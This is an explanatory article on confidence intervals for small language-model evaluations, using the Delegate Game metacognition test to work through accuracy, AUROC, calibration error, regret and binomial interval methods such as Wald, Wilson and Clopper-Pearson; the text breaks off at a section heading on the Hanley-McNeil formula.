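# Confidence intervals for accuracy, AUROC, calibration error and regret in small AI evaluations

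## What does a delegation test measure, and what does a confidence interval say about it?

A delegation test is an evaluation in which a large language model either answers each question or hands it to a teammate. The teammate may be a person, another model or a simulated partner whose accuracy the experimenter sets. A model that can predict which questions it will get wrong should hand those over and answer the rest. Researchers therefore use these tests to study metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own internal states and act on them.

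A delegation test produces five numbers: how often the model delegated, how accurate it was on the questions it kept, how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC), how far its confidence was from its actual accuracy (expected calibration error, or ECE), and how many points its decisions lost (regret). Evaluators often compute these from a few dozen or a few hundred questions. A different sample of questions would have given different numbers, and a confidence interval is the usual way to show how different they might have been. The interval's width depends on the number of questions and on how good the model and the teammate are.

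### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025) introduced the Delegate Game, a well-documented delegation test, in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR (Ackerman, 2026). The idea comes from animal research in which experimenters let an animal opt out of trials when it is uncertain. Ackerman wanted to avoid asking models about their confidence directly, because a system trained on much of what humans have written can produce convincing introspective prose without introspecting.

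In a baseline test, the model first answers every question itself, and the evaluator records whether it was right. The delegation game then runs in a new prompt, which opens with 50 of these questions. For each one, the model sees its own baseline answer, but not whether it was correct, and whether the teammate got the question right, so it can estimate how good the teammate is. It then answers or delegates each new question, aiming to maximise the number the team gets right. According to a reply in the comments on *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, an interim report on the game, 50 questions give enough data for a decent estimate of ability and still fit in the model's context window.

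A trial is one question put to the model in the evaluation, with one recorded decision or answer, and n is the number of trials. The 50 shown questions don't count as trials because they only limit what the model can know about the teammate. When Ackerman let Claude Opus 4.1 explain its choices, the model estimated that the teammate got 36% to 38% correct, close to the true 40%. Its estimates of its own score ranged from 22% to 64% and had no consistent basis.

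Ackerman used 447 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and 500 from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. Because the two sets differ in both subject and format, he added a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. The 17 models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba and were released between February 2024 and August 2025, so the results describe an older generation of systems. Baseline accuracy ranged from 30% to 75% on the multiple-choice questions and from 9% to 42% on the short-answer ones.

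The paper's main measure is a partial correlation, which measures how strongly being right at baseline correlates with answering in the game, after adjusting for surface features such as question length. A perfect score would be 1, and the highest value across all models and question sets was 0.3. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested models' stated confidence and found no significant metacognition in any domain. Both results can be true, because Moran and Whiting tested verbal reports and Ackerman tested decisions. But with effects this small, the conclusion depends heavily on whether the confidence interval includes zero. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* also applies the game to the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, alongside a task that asks for confidence directly.

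### Fifty trials in a two-by-two table

In an invented evaluation with 50 trials, the model got 25 questions right and 25 wrong at baseline. In the game it answered 32 and delegated 18, as follows.

| | Answered | Delegated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at baseline | 17 (RA) | 8 (RD) | 25 (n₁) |
| Wrong at baseline | 15 (WA) | 10 (WD) | 25 (n₀) |
| Total | 32 | 18 | 50 (n) |

A model with perfect self-knowledge would have put all 50 trials into RA and WD. Each metric uses the four cells differently. In the formulas, t is the teammate's accuracy, the probability that the teammate answers a delegated question correctly.

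| Metric | Formula | Value here | Trials behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy (p) | (RA + RD) / n | 25/50 = 0.50 | all 50 |
| Delegation rate | (RD + WD) / n | 18/50 = 0.36 | all 50 |
| Accuracy when answering | RA / (RA + WA) | 17/32 = 0.53 | the 32 answered |
| AUROC of the decision | ½ × (RA/n₁ + WD/n₀) | ½ × (0.68 + 0.40) = 0.54 | 25 right against 25 wrong |
| ECE | sum over bins of (bin size / n) × gap in the bin | needs a confidence number for each trial | all 50, split into bins |
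| Regret against hindsight | [WA × t + RD × (1 − t)] / n | 0.258 if t = 0.7 | all 50, with losses on 23 |

Accuracy when answering is the easiest of these to over-read. Here it exceeds baseline accuracy by three percentage points, whereas *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* describes a gain of 25 points as typical for the models that succeeded on GPQA. The level by itself reveals little. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) found that accuracy after selective answering depends mainly on base accuracy, while the gain over baseline follows how much information a model's confidence carries about its correctness. A strong model that delegates at random will still look accurate on the questions it keeps. (The table also credits each answered question with its baseline result, although models sometimes change their answers in the game.)

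AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with half credit for ties. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and random ranking gives 0.5 on average. In the example, the only sign of confidence is the decision itself, so answering counts as high confidence and delegating as low. There are 25 × 25 = 625 pairs of one right and one wrong trial. In 17 × 10 = 170 of them, the model answered the right one and delegated the wrong one, which earns full credit. In 8 × 15 = 120, it did the reverse, which earns none. The other 335 pairs are ties and earn half credit. The AUROC is therefore (170 + 167.5) / 625 = 0.54, barely above chance.

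Omitting the half credit for ties can change the AUROC substantially. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that counts only strictly higher confidence. Applied literally to this table, it would yield 170/625, or 0.27, making the model look much worse than chance. Ties are common even when models state confidence as a percentage. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, observed that Qwen3-32B produced only eight distinct confidence values on a whole dataset, and more than half were exactly 95%. Token probabilities, the weights a model assigns to its possible next words, give a finer scale where developers expose them. Ackerman found AUROC values between 0.5 and 0.75 using token probabilities as the confidence signal.

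ECE measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) defines confidence as calibrated if predictions with confidence p are correct with probability p. To compute ECE, the evaluator sorts trials into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and observed accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. The two-by-two table alone is not enough to compute ECE because it contains no confidence numbers. Suppose the model had stated 80% on every question it answered and 40% on every question it delegated. The expected number correct would be 25.6 of the 32 answered questions and 7.2 of the 18 delegated ones, while the observed numbers were 17 and 8. The ECE is (8.6 + 0.8) / 50 = 0.188, nearly all of it from overconfidence on the answered questions.

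ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, though a reader can sometimes work this out from its accuracy and mean confidence. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) asked the small model GPT-4.1 nano to choose between two diagnoses and state its confidence each time. Accuracy was 93.5% and mean confidence was 78.4%, and the ECE of 0.151 exactly equals the difference between them. ECE averages the absolute gaps between accuracy and confidence across bins, so it equals the overall difference only when those gaps all have the same sign. The model must therefore have been underconfident in practically every bin.

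A model can have good ranking without good calibration, or the reverse. Raising all of a model's confidences by the same amount changes ECE but leaves AUROC unchanged. *Chinese Decision* (2026) describes a family of three models for decision tasks. The largest has the highest ECE but is the best for threshold-based deferral, because its confidences better separate its errors from its correct answers. An evaluator who cares about delegation would pick it, provided they set the threshold using labelled data from their own application.

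Regret measures the points lost through the model's decisions to answer or delegate. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) applies the same loss function to whoever answers, the model if it keeps the question and the human if it defers. With one point per correct answer, the losses occur in the two off-diagonal cells. The model answered 15 questions wrongly, and the teammate would have earned an average of t points on each. It also delegated 8 questions it could have answered, losing an average of 1 − t points on each. At t = 0.7 the total loss is 15 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.3 = 12.9 points, or 0.258 per trial.

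That figure compares the model with a policy that knows in hindsight which questions the model will get right, which no real decision-maker knows. Regret depends heavily on the reference policy, so a value is hard to interpret unless that policy is stated. Always delegating to this teammate would score 0.70, and against that simpler policy the model's expected score of (17 + 18 × 0.7) / 50 = 0.592 gives a regret of only 0.108. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), which benchmarks reliance on imperfect partners, uses a third reference. It defines regret as the excess expected cost of an action over the best action given the evidence available at that moment. A perfect reasoner with imperfect information has zero regret on this measure but positive regret against the hindsight policy.

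Ackerman combines the same two kinds of error in a teammate-weighted confidence score, which is the rate of wrongly answered questions times t, minus the rate of wrongly delegated ones times (1 − t). Unlike regret, which adds the two losses, this score subtracts one from the other, so its sign shows the direction of the bias. If we take the rates within each row of the table, the example gives 0.60 × 0.7 − 0.32 × 0.3 = 0.324. The score is positive, so the model delegated less than it should have.

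### What the 95% refers to

All these values are estimates. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, calls the result of a language model evaluation a noisy estimate of a population quantity. The standard error is the standard deviation the estimate would have over many repetitions of the evaluation. A confidence interval is a range computed from the data so that, over many repetitions, a stated share of such ranges, here 95%, would contain the true value. The half-width is half the interval's length, the number written after a plus-or-minus sign.

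In Chu and Huang's results, GPT-6 Luna made optimal choices at all three stages in 74.7% of 324 scenarios, with an interval from 70.0% to 79.3%. On a separate test with 36 pairs of partner histories, it got 80.6% of the pairs right, with an interval from 65.0% to 90.2%. The half-widths are about 4.7 and 12.6 points. The wider interval is also lopsided, extending almost 16 points below the estimate and under 10 above it, which a single plus-or-minus figure would hide.

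A 95% interval procedure can produce intervals that contain the true value less than 95% of the time. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the proportion of samples whose interval contains the true value, and measures it by drawing many samples from a population with a known true proportion. A 95% procedure with 85% coverage misses the true value in 15% of samples instead of 5%. High coverage is not enough, since an interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true proportion but tells the reader nothing about it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) therefore evaluates procedures by both coverage and width.

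For metrics without a convenient formula, evaluators often use the bootstrap, as Ackerman did. From the 50 original trials, the evaluator draws 50 at random, putting each back before the next draw, so some trials appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator computes the AUROC of this new sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting values form a 95% percentile bootstrap interval. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses 10,000 resamples and points out that they are not additional data. They make the computed percentiles more stable, but the sample size is still the number of evaluated examples, which is only 45 in one of that paper's sets. With so few trials, the bootstrap can be unreliable, according to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025).

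In the formal definition of a 95% confidence interval, as *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* stresses, the true value is fixed and the interval is random. Before anyone sees the data, the interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* uses the name Fundamental Confidence Fallacy for the mistake of assigning that same probability to the particular interval computed from the data.

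Suppose an evaluator has tested a model on all 447 GPQA questions and knows that it gets 48% of them right. A random draw of 50 questions happens to include 33 that the model gets right, and a standard formula gives a 95% interval from 52% to 78%. The evaluator knows this interval is wrong because it excludes 48%, so they would give it no chance of being correct, let alone a 95% chance. The formula is still a good one, because most draws of 50 give intervals that contain 48%. In an ordinary evaluation, the evaluator doesn't have the full result and can't tell whether the interval from their draw contains the true accuracy.

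*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that Bayesian credible intervals can have the more intuitive reading, but they require a prior distribution, which is a further assumption about which values were plausible beforehand. The same guide adds that even the long-run 95% of a confidence interval holds only if all the assumptions behind the computation are correct. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports the misreading in every population studied, including people with long experience.

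A confidence interval also depends on what counts as a repetition. If an evaluator put the same 50 questions to the same model again, with its output set to be as repeatable as possible, the table would barely change, and an interval about those exact questions would be very narrow. NIST, the US standards institute, asks evaluators in AI 800-3 to define which accuracy they mean. As the trade outlet Executive Gov summarises it, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. The 50-trial example concerns generalized accuracy, so each imagined repetition draws 50 new questions.

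### Why n overstates the evidence

Baseline accuracy fixes the row totals before the model makes any delegation decisions. With 50 trials, 50% accuracy gives 25 right and 25 wrong, and 90% would give 45 and 5. AUROC compares the two rows, so extra right trials can't make up for a shortage of wrong ones. If one of the 25 wrong trials in the example moved from delegated to answered, AUROC would fall by 0.02. With only five wrong trials, the same move would lower it by 0.10. Very hard questions leave too few right trials instead. At the 9% baseline accuracy of the weakest short-answer result in Ackerman's study, a sample of 50 contains four or five.

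The teammate's accuracy affects how many trials fall in each column. Ackerman reports that virtually all the models delegated more when the teammate was better, though some hesitated to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. If a strong teammate led a model to delegate 40 of 50 questions, accuracy when answering would be based on only ten trials, and each would change it by ten percentage points. The row totals would stay the same, but most pairs would be ties. If a model answers five questions, all correctly, and delegates the other 45, its accuracy when answering is 100%, but its AUROC is ½ × (5/25 + 25/25) = 0.60. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a second interim report on the game, describes the effect in general terms, noting that too much delegation obscures a real signal that appears on only a small minority of items.

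Benchmarks with several hundred items can have this problem too. Chu and Huang measured how often models pay for an unnecessary check on a partner. They could compute this rate only for the 32 of their 324 scenarios where skipping the check was optimal. Gemini 3.8 Flash bought the check in 26 of those 32, so its 81.3% rate is based on about a tenth of the benchmark.

Nazzal's medical study has 135 trials, of which 108 have a correct answer. The model got 101 of those right and 7 wrong, and the breakdown by condition shows that all seven errors were in two of the twelve types of case. The reported AUROC of 0.876 compares the 101 right trials with the 7 wrong ones, so each wrong trial has a weight of one seventh. If the model's confidence on one wrong trial had been higher than on every right trial, instead of lower than on all of them, the AUROC would have dropped by 0.14.

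## How wide is the interval around a rate from a few dozen trials?

The delegation rate, baseline accuracy and accuracy when answering are all rates of the form x / m, where m is the number of trials that could have had a certain outcome and x is the number that did. In the 50-trial example, the delegation rate is 18 / 50 and accuracy when answering is 17 / 32. With 50 trials, a 95% interval around a rate near 50% extends about 13 percentage points to each side. The interval is narrower near 0% and 100%, but the usual formula is least reliable there.

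### The textbook interval

Suppose each trial scores 1 or 0 and the true rate is r. A single score then has variance r(1 − r), and the average of m independent scores has variance r(1 − r)/m. The standard error is the square root of that. According to the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. In about 95% of repetitions, therefore, the observed rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of r. In those same repetitions, r lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. Nobody knows r, so the formula uses the observed rate in its place:

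x/m ± 1.96 × √[(x/m) × (1 − x/m) / m]

This is the Wald interval. For the delegation rate it gives 0.36 ± 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 50), or 0.36 ± 0.133, which is 22.7% to 49.3%. Since m is under a square root, halving the width takes four times as many trials.

The formula approximates a whole-number count with a smooth normal curve, and it computes the standard error from the observed rate instead of the true one. The second approximation causes the most obvious failures. If the model delegated 0 of 50 questions, the estimated standard error would be zero and the interval would run from 0% to 0%, as if 50 trials had proved that the model never delegates. The ordinary bootstrap fails in the same way, because every resample of 50 zeros contains only zeros. With one, two or three delegations in 50, the Wald interval has some width, but its lower limit is negative.

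Both problems occur with real benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* plots intervals for language models on 20 tasks in which an agent spells out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter, and on 15 problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. Some of the CLT intervals have zero width, and others extend below 0% or above 100%.

Low coverage is harder to notice because the interval looks normal. A model whose true accuracy is 95% will answer all the questions on a 20-question test correctly about 36% of the time. Each time, the Wald interval will be the single point 100%, which misses the true value, so coverage is about 64%.

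The 95% Wald interval is more reliable for rates in the middle of the scale, but its coverage can still fall below 95%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta calculated its exact coverage for many combinations of true rate and sample size in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001). At a true rate of 50%, coverage is 91.9% with 40 trials. Much of the shortfall comes from two results. If the model gets 14 of 40 right, the interval is 35% ± 14.8 points and ends at 49.8%, just below the true rate. If it gets 26 of 40 right, the interval misses by the same amount on the other side. Together these two results occur in 4.2% of repetitions.

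Because one result can move in or out like this, coverage rises and falls as m changes. At a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 trials and 90.4% with 18. Textbooks often allow the Wald interval if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least five, but the 40-trial case meets this rule easily, with 20 of each. Brown and colleagues show that under this rule, worst-case coverage tends to a limit no higher than 87.5% as the number of trials grows.

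### Better intervals for the same data

The Wilson interval, from 1927, corrects the standard error. It takes each candidate value r₀ for the true rate, works out the standard error that r₀ would imply, and keeps r₀ if the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors. In symbols, it keeps every r₀ for which |x/m − r₀| ≤ 1.96 × √[r₀(1 − r₀)/m]. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, whose two solutions are the limits. With z = 1.96, they are:

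[x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(m − x)/m + z²/4)] / (m + z²)

For 18 successes in 50 trials, z² is 3.84, so the centre is (18 + 1.92)/53.84 = 0.370 and the half-width is 0.129, which gives an interval from 24.1% to 49.9%. The centre is slightly closer to 50% than the observed 36%, as if the evaluator had added about four trials, half of them successes. This shift keeps the limits between 0% and 100% and gives the interval some width even when x is 0 or m.

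The Wilson formula also shows how precisely anyone could estimate a teammate's accuracy from the 50 example questions in the Delegate Game. If the teammate's answers are independent draws and it gets 20 right, the interval is 27.6% to 53.8%. The same formula accounts for the lopsided interval around GPT-6 Luna's score in Chu and Huang's partner-history test. Luna got 29 of 36 pairs right, for which the formula gives exactly the reported interval of 65.0% to 90.2%.

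Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, turned this into an easily remembered rule. Since z² is close to 4, the evaluator can add two successes and two failures to the data and then use the Wald formula. For the delegation rate, the adjusted count is 20 of 54, which gives an interval of 24.2% to 49.9%. The limits can still fall outside the possible range, as with 0 of 50, where the formula gives −1.3% to 8.7% and the evaluator has to cut the interval off at zero.

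The Clopper-Pearson interval is calculated from the exact binomial probability of each possible count, not from a normal curve. Its lower limit is the rate at which x or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would. When x is 0 the lower limit is 0%, and when x is m the upper limit is 100%. This construction guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, so statisticians call the interval exact. The guarantee also makes it wider, at 22.9% to 50.8% for the delegation rate. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on the guarantee. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) reports that it was still very common in applied work.

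A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution over the true rate. A Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b, is convenient because a Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(x + a, m − x + b) after x successes in m trials. Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves a 95% credible interval. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates as equally plausible. With 18 successes in 50 trials, it becomes Beta(19, 33), which gives an interval from 24.1% to 49.9%. Brown and colleagues prefer the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which influences the result a little less than the uniform prior does.

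The Clopper-Pearson limits also come from Beta distributions. The lower limit uses Beta(x, m − x + 1), which has one success fewer than the uniform-prior posterior, and the upper limit uses Beta(x + 1, m − x), which has one failure fewer. The Clopper-Pearson interval is wider because removing a success lowers the lower limit and removing a failure raises the upper limit.

| Method | 18 of 50 | 17 of 32 | 0 of 50 | 36 of 36 |
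|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 22.7% to 49.3% | 35.8% to 70.4% | 0% to 0% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 24.1% to 49.9% | 36.4% to 69.1% | 0% to 7.1% | 90.4% to 100% |
| Agresti-Coull, cut off at 0% and 100% | 24.2% to 49.9% | 36.5% to 69.1% | 0% to 8.7% | 88.2% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 22.9% to 50.8% | 34.7% to 70.9% | 0% to 7.1% | 90.3% to 100% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 24.1% to 49.9% | 36.4% to 69.2% | 0.05% to 7.0% | 90.5% to 99.9% |

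In the first two columns, the choice of method moves a limit by less than two points, which is small compared with the width of any interval. For accuracy when answering, all five methods give an interval from the mid-thirties to about 70%. These intervals are far too wide to confirm the model's three-point gain over baseline, but they all exclude an accuracy of about 75%, which is what the 25-point gain typical of successful models on GPQA would mean here.

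The method matters in the last two columns, where the Wald interval fails completely and the others agree to within a few points. The Beta interval has a minor flaw here, because cutting 2.5% from both ends excludes a rate of exactly 0% even when the model has never delegated. For the Jeffreys version, Brown and colleagues therefore set the lower limit to 0 when x is 0 and the upper limit to 1 when x is m.

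### When the count is zero

A model that never delegates in 50 trials may still delegate occasionally. If its true delegation rate were 1%, it would make no delegations in 50 trials about 60% of the time, so the result is hardly evidence against a 1% rate. If the true rate is r, the probability of zero delegations in m trials is (1 − r)^m. For m = 50, this probability falls to 2.5% at r = 7.1%, which is why the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval has its upper limit there.

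When an event never occurs in m trials, the rule of three gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on its rate r, with the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. Solving (1 − r)^m = 0.05 gives a rate of approximately 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 50 trials the rule gives 6%, and the exact solution is 5.8%. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% on the upper side. Agresti and Coull give the matching shortcut as 3.69/m, or 7.4% for 50 trials.

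An evaluator can use the one-sided bound if they decided in advance to ask only how high the rate could be. If they would have reported both limits for any other result, they should keep the two-sided 7.1%, because switching after seeing a zero makes the interval look tighter than the procedure justifies.

The same methods give a lower bound for a perfect score. If a model got all 36 of Chu and Huang's pairs right, the Wilson interval would start at 90.4%, so a true error rate of almost one in ten would be compatible with that score. The rule of three would give a one-sided lower bound of 1 − 3/36, or 91.7%.

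### The dispute over the central limit theorem

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a widely used guide to language model evaluation, recommends the Wald interval when the scores have finite variance and the number of questions is large. It advises evaluators to compute standard errors from the CLT and to form 95% intervals as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Like the 50-trial example, the guide treats the questions as a random draw from a larger population. It considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages.

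*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, is a direct reply, though its full title limits the objection to evaluations with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints". The paper points out that evaluations of advanced skills are often that small because good questions are expensive to write and grade. Large benchmarks also tend to consist of small sub-tasks, and the paper argues that evaluators should analyse each one separately.

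They tested the methods by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 artificial evaluations at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They repeated this five times with different random seeds. At 100 questions, the 95% CLT intervals had 92.5% coverage. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to it even in the smallest samples.

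The 92.5% is an average over all possible accuracies, weighted equally. Agresti and Coull calculated the same kind of average in 1998 without simulation, and got 92.2% for the Wald interval at 100 trials. In their results, the Wald interval gets worse quickly as the sample shrinks.

| Average coverage of 95% intervals | 30 trials | 50 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 87.5% | 90.1% | 92.2% |
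| Wilson | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.3% | 96.9% | 96.5% |

A common remedy is to replace 1.96 with the slightly larger multiplier from the t-distribution, which statisticians use for small samples of normally distributed data. At 50 trials, this raises average coverage only from 90.1% to 90.5%, because it widens intervals by a small percentage and leaves those of zero width unchanged.

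This comparison favors the Bayesian method because it averages over a uniform distribution of true rates, which is also the method's prior. When the true rates come from the prior that the analysis assumes, a 95% credible interval has exactly 95% average coverage by construction. Tests with other distributions are more informative about the Bayesian method. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova kept the uniform prior but drew the true accuracies from distributions concentrated near 50%, 83% or 17%. The Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples but improved quickly as the samples grew. The researchers also ran 3,000 simulated evaluations at each of three fixed accuracies (50%, 80% and 95%) and describe the results as much the same. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so its good performance doesn't depend on the true rates matching one.

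Coverage at a fixed true rate matters because an evaluator tests a particular model, not an average over all possible ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) measured coverage at true rates of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, with samples of 10 to 250. With samples under 50, Wald coverage was often around 92.5% at rates of 50% to 70%. At higher rates, it was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. The simulation used only rates of 50% and above, but coverage is symmetric around 50%, so it is the same for a model with 10% accuracy as for one with 90%.

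The percentile bootstrap did little better than the Wald interval in this study, and at a true rate of 95% it rarely reached 95% coverage. Anglin proposes a pseudo-count bootstrap, in which the evaluator adds one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data, draws resamples of size m + 2, and takes percentiles as usual. If all 36 of 36 trials succeeded, the resamples would come from 37 successes and one failure, so some would contain failures and the interval would no longer have zero width. In the simulations, the pseudo-count bootstrap's coverage was consistently at or above 95%.

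There is little reason to use the pseudo-count bootstrap for a simple rate, since the Wilson formula works without resampling. It is more useful for metrics that have no convenient formula. Anglin tested it on the F1 score, which combines two conditional rates from a two-by-two table, by adding one artificial case to each of the four cells. In tests that assumed 10% of cases were positive, with samples of 30 to 100, the ordinary bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage, while the pseudo-count version was almost always at 95%. An evaluator could make the same adjustment to the delegation table by using 18, 9, 16 and 11 trials in the four cells instead of 17, 8, 15 and 10. But the F1 results don't establish that the method would work equally well for AUROC or regret.

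Wilson intervals can have low coverage when the true rate is very close to 0% or 100%. With 100 trials, coverage falls to 83.8% at a true rate of about 0.2%. But Agresti and Coull found that with 50 trials, Wilson coverage is below 90% for only 0.3% of possible true rates. Their own interval avoids these dips, and its coverage never falls below 92% with more than ten trials, but it is somewhat wider. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, confirmed that it is always the widest of the alternatives they compared.

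The differences between the recommendations are mainly a matter of taste. Brown and colleagues suggest Wilson or Jeffreys intervals for up to 40 trials and Agresti-Coull for more. Anglin prefers Agresti-Coull for any number of trials because it is simple, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Wilson is a sensible default for a delegation test with a few dozen trials, and the free Python library SciPy computes it in one line.

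### Where the simple formula is good enough

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller assumes a large number of questions and suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova accept that the CLT works well with thousands of examples, and say that no single sample size separates safe from unsafe use. They still object to using it by default, because better methods are just as easy to use and work as well in large samples.

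The choice between Wald and Wilson intervals matters little when there are several hundred trials and the rate is moderate. In Chu and Huang's main benchmark, GPT-6 Luna made the optimal choice in 242 of 324 scenarios, which gives a Wald interval of 70.0% to 79.4% and a Wilson interval of 69.7% to 79.1%. That difference shouldn't change anyone's conclusion. The choice also matters little for a baseline accuracy measured on all 447 of Ackerman's GPQA questions, as long as the model isn't close to a perfect score.

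Even 164 questions can be enough for practical purposes. Miller uses an invented score of 83.6% on HumanEval, a coding test of that size. The Wald interval would be 77.9% to 89.3%, and Wilson's would be 77.2% to 88.5%. (Miller's table gives a standard error of 3.2 points for this score, although the formula for right-or-wrong scores gives 2.9.)

The Wald interval can be unreliable even with many trials if the outcome is rare. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the true rate is 0.5%, and the interval's coverage falls from 94.5% with 591 trials to 79.2% with 592. It falls because the interval for x = 1, a result that occurs about 15% of the time, has an upper limit just above 0.5% with 591 trials and just below it with 592. An evaluator measuring how often a model delegates to a useless teammate could have the same problem, with many hundreds of trials but only a handful of delegations.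 The smaller of the two counts, successes or failures, is a better guide to the interval's reliability than the number of trials, m.

With enough questions, the CLT method also works for scores between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, or the average of several attempts. Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals don't cover such fractional scores because they assume that each trial is a success or a failure. Miller's general formula estimates the variance from the scores themselves. He notes that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the formula for right-or-wrong answers on fractional scores too, which tends to make the intervals too wide. His framework also extends to groups of related questions.

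If an evaluator reports x and m along with an interval, readers can calculate the other types of interval themselves. They may not be able to do so from a rate and a plus-or-minus figure alone, particularly when the rate applies to a subset of the trials.

### Rates that use only some of the trials

Accuracy when answering is a conditional rate because it counts only trials in which the model answered. Estimating it precisely therefore takes more trials in total. In Anglin's example, an evaluator wants to estimate the share of positive cases that a classifier finds, and needs 99 positive cases for the desired precision. If only a quarter of all texts are positive, the evaluator has to label 396 texts.

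In a delegation test, a model answers few questions itself when its teammate is strong. The Wilson intervals below are for a hypothetical model that delegates a varying number of 50 questions and answers 60% of the rest correctly.

| Delegated | Right / answered | Interval for accuracy when answering | Interval for delegation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24/40 | 44.6% to 73.7% | 11.2% to 33.0% |
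| 30 | 12/20 | 38.7% to 78.1% | 46.2% to 72.4% |
| 40 | 6/10 | 31.3% to 83.2% | 67.0% to 88.8% |
| 45 | 3/5 | 23.1% to 88.2% | 78.6% to 95.7% |

As delegations rise from 30 to 45, the interval around the delegation rate narrows, but the interval around accuracy widens because the model answers fewer questions. With five answers, the accuracy interval covers about two-thirds of the scale. Even 5 correct out of 5 gives a Wilson interval from 56.6% to 100%, while the Wald formula gives an interval of zero width at 100%. If the model delegates every question, accuracy when answering is undefined.

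These intervals are calculated for a fixed number of answered questions, which an evaluator doesn't know when planning a test. If a model delegates 80% of the time, the evaluator would need 160 trials to get an average of 32 answers, and the actual number would vary between repetitions.

With a weak teammate, the model answers most questions itself, so the scarce trials are instead the delegated ones. Those trials show whether the model handed over the questions it would have got wrong. In the 50-trial example, the model had been right at baseline on 8 of the 18 questions it delegated. The Wilson interval for that rate is 24.6% to 66.3%, which is wider than the interval for accuracy when answering. With only five delegations, the evaluator could say very little about how well the model chose what to delegate.

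Grouping the questions by baseline result instead of by decision removes the teammate's influence on m, which is then 25 for each row of the table. The model answered 17 of the 25 questions it had got right at baseline, a rate of 68% with an interval from 48.4% to 82.8%. It delegated 10 of the 25 it had got wrong, a rate of 40% with an interval from 23.4% to 59.3%. The AUROC of the decision is the average of these two rates, so uncertainty in either rate adds to the uncertainty in the AUROC.

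## How does the model's baseline accuracy change AUROC and its interval?

AUROC compares every right trial with every wrong one, so the number of pairs can make a small evaluation look large. Forty-five right and 5 wrong trials make 225 pairs, but each wrong trial appears in 45 of them. One error made with very high confidence can therefore put a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order.

Baseline accuracy determines the size of the smaller group of answers, correct or incorrect, which limits the precision of AUROC. It also changes the highest AUROC a model can reach, even if the model's confidence in each answer equals its probability of being correct. Adding trials doesn't remove this second effect.

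### The Hanley-McNeil formula

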